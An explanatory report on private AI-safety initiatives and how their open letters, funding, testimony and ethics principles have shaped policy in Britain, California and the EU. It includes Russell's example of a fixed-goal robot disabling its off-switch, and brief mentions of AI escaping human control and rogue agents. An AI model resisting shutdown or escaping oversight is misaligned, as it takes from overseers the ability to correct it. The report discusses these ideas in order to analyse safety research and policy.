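# Private initiatives for human-compatible and responsible AI, and their influence on government policy

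## What are these private initiatives, and how can they affect government?

A private initiative on AI is a body, programme, statement or policy that comes from companies, non-profits, academics or funders rather than a government. Such initiatives have multiplied since about 2014, when deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, began producing strong results in image and speech recognition. They range from a research centre at Berkeley to an association of the largest AI developers. All have the stated aim of making AI safe and beneficial to people, and most are also meant to influence government policy on AI. They have had the most opportunity to do this in the United States, because the federal government relies heavily on companies' voluntary commitments.

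### Human-compatible AI and responsible AI

The phrase "human-compatible AI" comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine may do great damage pursuing the wrong one. He proposes that the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from how people behave.

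A household robot whose one fixed goal is to bring coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch because, as Russell put it in workshop slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot is instead unsure what its owner wants, it has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants coffee, and that a welcome trip is worth 10 points to the owner and an unwelcome one is worth minus 10. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 points on average (6 minus 4). Leaving the owner free to stop it is worth 6, because the owner will stop only the unwelcome trips. This calculation assumes that the owner knows what they want and uses the switch sensibly. Russell lists harder cases as open problems, including people whose preferences change and machines whose actions affect several people.

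"Responsible AI" is a broader and looser label, common in industry, for developing and using AI fairly, safely and accountably. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists typical concerns: AI's safety, trustworthiness, fairness and transparency, and its intended and unintended effects on people and society.

Russell worries about machines having the wrong objectives, a problem that grows more serious as they become more capable. Responsible AI mostly concerns how organisations build and use AI, including simple systems. If a bank's scoring program unfairly rejects loan applicants, that is a failure of responsible AI, even though nobody expects the program to resist being switched off. Both concerns can apply to the same system. Russell argues that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. These algorithms have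 the wrong objective, and a responsible company should also have looked for the harm.

They lead to different requests, though. A legislature can order fairness checks or disclosure now. For human-compatible AI, Russell thinks researchers must first agree on design templates, so that policymakers have concrete guidance on what to regulate. He is also unsure how anyone would enforce the resulting rules, given how badly the world has done at containing malicious software.

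### Five kinds of initiative

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, to reduce the risk that powerful technologies, especially AI, pose to humanity's survival. It makes grants, educates the public and lobbies in Washington, Brussels and the United Nations. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute's *Finances* page states that it takes no money from governments, Big Tech or any AI company, including Musk's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, $26.7 million of it on grants to other charities, and raised little new money that year.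 Buterin's gift accounts for most of its present scale, though the institute says he has no part in its decisions.

OpenAI is an example of a company founded with a public mission. When it launched in December 2015, it described itself as a non-profit research company that would advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit received far less, with under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

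The company added a for-profit business in 2019. That business is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose in its charter), and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it, as the company explained in *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation's grants that year totaled about $41 million.

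The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, is less commercial. According to its *About* page, it aims to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". Russell launched it in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

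The Partnership on AI brings together companies, charities and academics. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016 to work out best practices and improve public understanding, with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as co-chairs (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). Those companies and Apple supplied the early grants, and corporate contributions and philanthropic grants now fund it. Its bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies, and according to its *Transparency and Governance* page, the directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. It asks companies to give money without conditions, to keep funders from steering particular programmes. This protects projects from donors' instructions but does less about the general need to keep donors content.

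The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose six directors are all employees of its six member companies, several of them heads of policy or public affairs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023. In a joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised safety research, best practices and information-sharing about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member fees fund the forum, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) records operating revenue of $2 million in one year and $3 million in the next, far less than the Future of Life Institute's budget.

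These bodies are linked by funding and partnerships, so an official who hears the same advice from several of them may not be hearing independent opinions. The Future of Life Institute sponsors Russell's centre, and Tallinn, who sits on the institute's board, gave to the $12 million AI Safety Fund that the Frontier Model Forum now manages. The partner list in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* includes OpenAI, the institute and the centre.

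### From self-regulation to law

Private and public rules range from self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules, to binding law. Co-regulation falls between the two. Private bodies write or check the rules, and a government gives those rules legal force or supervises the people who apply them. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, for example, can take any of these forms.

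| | Who writes the test | Who checks | If a developer skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer or an industry body | The same developer or body | Embarrassment, perhaps expulsion from the body |
| Co-regulation | An industry or standards body, with a government's approval | A private auditor or industry body, with a public agency above it | The agency can impose a penalty |
| Binding law | A legislature or regulator | A regulator | A fine, or no permission to release |

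The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules are an example of self-regulation. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must show that it has safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The criteria include no penalty for a firm that completes its review and releases the model anyway.

A promise to a government can also carry no penalty for breaking it, even if a president attends the signing. When six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the United States as keeping to a self-regulatory framework.

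A plan from the same month shows that a scheme can move far along the scale with little change to its content. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Industry would provide most of the money, because the work needs scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reported that his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US brokers. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and most brokerage firms must by law belong to it, so a faithful copy would be co-regulation.

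Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies went ahead without federal oversight. The tests might be the same under either plan, but no public agency would be able to overrule the people setting them. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere is a competitor with its own interest in the matter, but the usual answer to such a complaint is a public agency with authority over the rule-writers.

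Medicines are a familiar example of testing required by law. A manufacturer must run trials, and a regulator must approve the drug before anyone may sell it. In 2019, Russell co-wrote an article in *Wired* that called for similar trials for AI algorithms.

### Four routes to government

An initiative can put a subject on the government's agenda. Open letters are the best-known tool for this, but initiatives also pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute, for example, spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025. Supporters don't have to agree on a remedy, which makes this the easiest way to influence government but also the one with the least predictable results. Officials may take up the subject and reject the campaigners' solution.

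A private initiative can also supply text for government to use. Legislators and their staff have little time and often lack technical knowledge, so a ready-made definition or list of duties is useful to them. Such text can come from ethics principles or from frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Private text can also win companies' support without becoming policy. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting called by King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. They are not yet public policy, and will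 become so only if a government writes them into a rule.

Private initiatives also influence government through people and money. The Frontier Model Forum states in *Our mission* that it does not lobby, yet it lists testimony to a House subcommittee on AI security in June 2026. These are compatible because a witness can inform legislators without asking them for a particular vote, but testimony still affects what legislators think is feasible. Grants can produce tools that officials later use. For example, the AI Safety Fund supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical virology, which regulators can now obtain. Sometimes a government asks for help directly. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's governor had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. Critics fear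 that when governments depend on help from the industry they regulate, the result is regulatory capture, in which policy serves that industry at the public's expense.

Finally, a voluntary scheme can forestall regulation by making a law seem unnecessary. This differs from federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces the laws of US states. Forestalling can happen in good faith, since a company may test its models diligently and a legislator may reasonably conclude that a statute can wait. The less innocent version is ethics washing, a display of ethical concern meant to avoid binding rules or criticism. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a survey of who can influence AI companies, mentions the worry that published principles could make companies appear to act in the public interest when they do not.

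### What would count as evidence of influence

Initiatives have an incentive to claim influence, because donors and members like to hear of it. In 2023 the Partnership on AI set up a policy committee with "a goal to inform effective public policy", as it announced in *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*. The committee's members included staff of the OECD and of Europe's standards organisations. This shows intent and access, but not whether any government acted differently as a result. Four kinds of evidence bear on that question.

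Matching text is the most tangible evidence of influence. If a bill shares an unusual definition, a numerical threshold or a whole clause with a private document, the match is hard to explain by chance, but words like "fairness" and "transparency" are too common to prove anything. The private document must also have come first. Ideally, the passage is missing from a draft of the bill written before the private proposal and present in one written after it. Even then, both may have copied an older source, so it helps if the bill's sponsor names the document or an agency cites it. Such statements also need some care, because politicians may be more willing to credit eminent scientists than a company's lobbyist.

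The hardest part of judging an initiative's influence is giving a plausible account of what would have happened without it. In 2020 Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped supplying facial recognition to police forces. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* traces this to non-profits, the public, governments and the companies' own managers acting at about the same time. Any one of these groups could claim credit, but the companies might have stopped without it. The same difficulty arises when a law follows a campaign, a scandal and a foreign statute in the same year. It helps a little to make comparisons, for instance with a similar state where nobody campaigned.

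OpenAI's restructuring does well on all four counts. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let it proceed. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. OpenAI set that mission itself, years before the agreements, and the officials' own documents rely on it. If OpenAI had begun as an ordinary business, the attorneys general would have had no charitable purpose to protect. The influence is narrow, however, because the agreements bind only one company.

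Forestalling is much harder to demonstrate, because there is no legal text to compare. The evidence has to come from abandoned bills and from officials who say they dropped them because of a voluntary scheme. Dates can rule out some accusations. The federal version of the standards authority stalled before the purely private plan appeared, so the private plan cannot have caused it to stall. The private plan could still weaken the case for the next proposal, which would show if a legislator or official cited the new authority as a reason to vote no.

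## Have they raised awareness of AI risk?

In October 2023 Britain's prime minister quoted an open letter about the dangers of AI in the speech that announced a state institute for testing AI. Americans have also grown more worried about AI since 2021. It is far harder to tell how much the letters contributed to that, because millions of people were already trying ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, when the best-known letters appeared.

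### The main statements

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a mild letter whose signatories, including Stephen Hawking, Musk, Russell and Hassabis, wanted more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. Officials were less interested in some signatories' longer-term fears. In October 2016 a White House committee on technology judged in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

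In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No major developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament, several of whom were negotiating the EU's AI Act, responded that they disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but shared its core message. They called on the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit on AI.

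On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the call for a pause, it proposed no remedy. Altman had not signed that call, but he signed this statement, as did Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning.

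Campaigners returned to specific demands in September 2025, when more than 200 public figures, ten of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. Russell's centre at Berkeley was one of the organisers. Two days after the launch at the United Nations, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He may not have had the campaign in mind, but his position left it little chance of success.

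In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that a year later Trump was still resisting a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, although by then even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for one.

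The latest statement is about a single company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". According to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), about 430 people had signed by the next evening. They included Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, but the center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*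 (2026) says only that it joined the coalition.

Such a broad coalition could agree on a complaint more easily than on a policy. The signatories object that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", an objection that people who dislike regulation can endorse. The Center for AI Safety's own charges, as Constantin lists them, include lobbying to weaken safety bills and dropping a pledge to pause. The joint text contains no requests to governments.

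Anthropic was defending its strategy before the statement appeared. The company describes the strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, provided that powerful AI really is coming anyway. The signatories complain that Anthropic is helping to bring it about. Even a well-intentioned company puts pressure on its rivals when it is at the front of a race.

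### From the 2023 statements to Bletchley Park

Britain is the best case for tracing how a warning about AI reached government, because ministers left a dated record. In the spring of 2023 they were mainly interested in economic growth. Their white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new regulator. On 24 April they announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI.

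The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. The government said they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed the extinction statement. Sunak responded on 31 May that the government "is looking very carefully at this", and on 7 June his office announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

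Sunak explained the purpose of the summit in a speech on 26 October. He read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts. He added that this was not a risk that people needed to be "losing sleep over right now". He also announced the AI Safety Institute, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but declined to "rush to regulate".

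The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

This is a strong case by the tests of influence set out earlier, because the private statement came first and the prime minister repeated it word for word and named its source. The evidence is weaker that events would have gone differently without it. The taskforce that became the institute already existed in April. European legislators had asked for a summit that same month, and the G7 leaders agreed in May to start talks on AI. Sunak had also heard about existential threats in person from three company heads before they signed the statement. The statement probably did more to make his interest respectable than to create it, since a prime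 minister who talks about human extinction needs the support of eminent people.

The March letter's authors did worse. Sunak gave the danger a summit and an institute, and no one in his government proposed a moratorium.

### Where American opinion stands

Most Americans now want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center carried out from 24 to 28 September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with "about right" as the other option. "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

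In a poll from the same month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. That wording makes it easy to express some concern, because "could potentially" covers very unlikely events, and a person can be somewhat concerned about such an event without thinking about it often.

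Other answers in the poll give a better idea of people's priorities. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about autonomous AI agents doing so. While 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, another 47% wanted them to slow down. The ban and the pause that campaigners have requested therefore have substantial support, but most people prefer something milder. Independent safety standards had far broader support, with 86% in favor of requiring them even if that slowed development.

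*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys to see how much the wording matters. It leaves out polls of self-selected volunteers, which can be badly wrong. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt equally both. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer; 55% said harm and 34% said good. Ipsos asked in October how good or bad AI was for society, and 17% answered "extremely bad" while 2% answered "extremely good". The share of positive answers varies a great deal with the wording, but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys.

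### What changed people's minds

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, with a small change of wording after the first. Pew Research Center gives these percentages of US adults:

| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
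| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 survey, in December of that year, and the 2023 survey, around the beginning of August. Both of the famous letters of 2023 appeared in that period, but so did GPT-4 and a run of news stories about chatbots that threatened users or made things up, and ChatGPT was spreading rapidly. An annual poll cannot separate the effects of these events. The years since then are more informative. The two campaigns of autumn 2025 had famous backers and plenty of coverage, but Pew's figure for concern rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026, which is too little to attribute to anything.

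Other repeated polls show a different pattern. Semafor reported that attitudes to AI in a Bentley University and Gallup poll improved for two years before worsening in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The improvement in Gallup's figures in the two years after the 2023 letters suggests that the letters did not cause lasting alarm.

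The recent worsening in views of AI seems to have more ordinary causes. In the Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports an October survey of 5,273 adults, which found that worry about AI's effects on the environment and on schools had risen sharply, driven by young adults. Neither subject is prominent in the letters.

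Security incidents may not have changed general attitudes much either. Warnings about rogue AI agents were widely reported shortly before Quinnipiac's September poll, but the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives was 53%, almost the same as in March. People could have become more afraid of rogue agents without changing their answer to this question.

There is similar evidence about politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and a new sample of 504 from 9 May to 20 June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two surveys, most of all among Republicans, a majority of whom were in favour by 2023. The researchers suggest ChatGPT as an explanation but say they cannot rule out other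 influences. The second survey began after the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out during it, on 30 May. The researchers compare the two years, but comparing the 2023 replies from before and after that date would be a rough test of the statement's effect.

Legislators also introduced many more AI bills over the same period. Hatz and colleagues count 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times the previous year's number, and 14 became law. Most of the state laws dealt with specific matters such as police use of AI, privacy and faked political advertisements, rather than the dangers described in the letters.

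Politicians' worries about AI can also come from sources unrelated to campaigning. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because the researcher decides who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

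In the first experiment, the warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment gave almost the same result, 0.25, though the effect was less certain when people answered on a ten-point scale. So warnings can change minds, but only a little. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten, on paid volunteers who answered in the same session, so we cannot tell from their results how long the effect lasts or whether a letter signed by Hinton would have a larger one.

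No study appears to have isolated the effect of the real letters on public opinion. The letters may well have taught people that experts discussed extinction, which would explain why pollsters now ask about it. The evidence that the letters caused the general rise in concern is weak.

### Advertising and distraction

Some critics think that warnings from AI companies are a form of advertising, because a product that could threaten civilisation must be very powerful. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accuses Anthropic of turning its models' bad behaviour into hype. One of her examples is the company's announcement that AI models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, which warns people who run computer networks but also appeals to customers for security tools.

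The objection that these warnings are advertising is weaker when the people making them have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and many of the other signatories are academics. The supposed advertising has not won over the public either. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors and corporate customers, whose money the companies want, may react differently. But a claim can help sales and still be true, and the critics' argument about motives is no substitute for testing the model.

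The other common objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Before ChatGPT and the letters of 2023, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already feared that stories about superintelligence would distract people from more pressing issues. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told their readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, similarly argues that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the everyday errors of chatbots.

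*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Logically, they can care about both, but the critics' claim is about what happens in practice, when time and money are short.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people rated present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than existential ones, and reading about extinction did not consistently change this. One result in the second experiment favoured the critics, as people who had read the existential warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

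Talk of extinction could still distract governments and funders from present harms even if it does not distract the public, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ministers have limited time, and money granted for one subject cannot be spent on another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. The American state laws of 2023 are consistent with that finding. But attention to present harms might have grown faster if ministers and journalists had heard less about extinction.

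The critics' best evidence comes from Britain. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. They complained that the government had concentrated on the most advanced models and left out the workers and communities already affected by AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Regulators responsible for discrimination and data protection could still police bias, but the country's best-known public body for testing AI would spend its money and expertise on other risks.

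## What did published ethics principles change?

Between 2016 and 2021, companies, non-profits, professional bodies and governments published scores of ethical principles for AI. Most were about fairness, privacy and openness rather than extinction, so critics who wanted more attention for present harms such as bias could already cite many of these documents. The principles were easy to publish and nobody could enforce them, but some of their content ended up in the European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024 that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI.

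### The documents and where they agree

The companies behind the Partnership on AI published a list of tenets when they launched it in September 2016. In one, they promised to seek to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Organisations that join must declare that they will try to uphold the tenets.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Five deal with research, thirteen with ethics and values, and the last five with AI far more capable than anything that existed then. Under Principle 10, highly autonomous systems should be designed so that people can be sure their goals and behaviour will align with human values, which is close to Stuart Russell's idea of human-compatible AI.

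The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards, published the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017, with contributions from 250 people. It recommended that designers put human well-being first. In June 2018, Google published a list of aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a separate list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons.

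Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents setting out ethics principles for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Together, the United States and Britain accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued any. The five most common principles were transparency (in 73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84, and only 14 documents mentioned sustainability.

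Much of this agreement was only in wording, since "transparency" could mean publishing source code, telling people they are dealing with a machine, or explaining a particular decision. The proposed remedies also varied by organization. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

Jobin and colleagues also found principles that conflict, with little guidance on which should take priority. For example, developers often need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but under privacy principles people should have more control over their data. A hospital whose diagnostic program works badly for a minority needs more records from that minority, and the patients may reasonably refuse to share them.

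### A resolution in California

In 2018, the California Legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles without changing their wording. Its resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles*, reprinted all 23 and expressed support for them as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy on it. Nobody voted against the resolution, and the only action it required was for a clerk to send copies of it to its author.

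Principle 14 of the Asilomar AI Principles probably began with the technology companies. It reads "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is almost identical to a promise made four months earlier by the Partnership on AI, a corporate consortium. Within two years, California had adopted this wording as one of its official guiding values.

California's legislators named the Asilomar AI Principles as their source and the texts match, so there is little doubt that they copied the principles. The endorsement is poor evidence that policy changed, though. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

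The Assembly adopted an almost identical resolution in August 2023 by 74 votes to 0, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023), which lists a referral to a Senate committee as the last step. But the appropriations committees, which examine what bills will cost, held back two bills that year that would have had legal effect, according to *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One would have regulated automated decision tools, and the other would have created a state office for AI.

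### From AI4People to the AI Act

The European route was longer and had more effect. The AI4People project was launched at the European Parliament in February 2018, with a scientific committee led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. That November, the paper *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018) compared six sets of principles, including the Asilomar principles, the IEEE's principles and the Partnership's tenets, and condensed their 47 principles into five.

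Four of the five principles come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. Floridi and colleagues added "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it.

The European Commission had by then appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, to write ethics guidelines. Three weeks after the AI4People paper, the group published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The draft adopted all five principles, credited the project, and traced the unusual word "explicability" to the paper in a footnote. This is strong evidence of influence, though Floridi and several of his co-authors also sat on the expert group, so the group was partly adopting its own members' work.

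The wording changed as the principles were written into law. The last column of this table gives the closest match among the seven principles in the AI Act's preamble.

| AI4People, November 2018 | Expert group's draft, December 2018 | Expert group's final text, April 2019 | AI Act, Recital 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | "Do good" | No separate principle | Societal and environmental well-being |
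| Non-maleficence | "Do no harm" | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
| Autonomy | "Preserve human agency" | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Justice | "Be fair" | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Explicability | "Operate transparently" | Explicability | Transparency |

The two remaining principles in the preamble are accountability and "privacy and data governance". Floridi and colleagues had treated accountability as part of explicability, and privacy as part of avoiding harm.

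In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, lists beneficence among the points its members disputed most. A duty to avoid harm is much easier to turn into a rule than a duty to do good, since a regulator can investigate an injury but would struggle to say how much good a company must do.

The AI4People Institute, which continues the project, overstates its influence when it claims that the expert group "fully adopted" its framework and that the AI Act originated in its own work. The group's final guidelines left out one of the framework's five principles. The Commission had announced in April 2018, seven months before the AI4People paper, that it wanted ethics guidelines and would review the law, and the European Parliament had asked for legislation on robots in 2017.

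The Act refers to the guidelines mainly in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain what a law is for. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but nobody can be fined for violating a recital. The legislators wrote in Recital 7 that common rules for high-risk AI should take the guidelines into account. In Recital 27, they listed the seven principles, called them "non-binding", and recommended them as a basis for codes of conduct. Article 95 also mentions the guidelines, but only as something voluntary codes may include.

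Many of the duties in the EU AI Act's articles cover the same subjects as the ethics principles in Recital 27. In that recital, human oversight means that people can appropriately control and oversee a system. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Other articles require good data, automatic records, instructions for users, accuracy and robustness, but the Act mostly leaves environmental well-being to voluntary codes.

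California copied a private text in full but gave it no legal force. EU legislators turned several of AI4People's concerns into enforceable requirements, though they dropped most of its vocabulary, including "explicability".

### What 24 companies did about their principles

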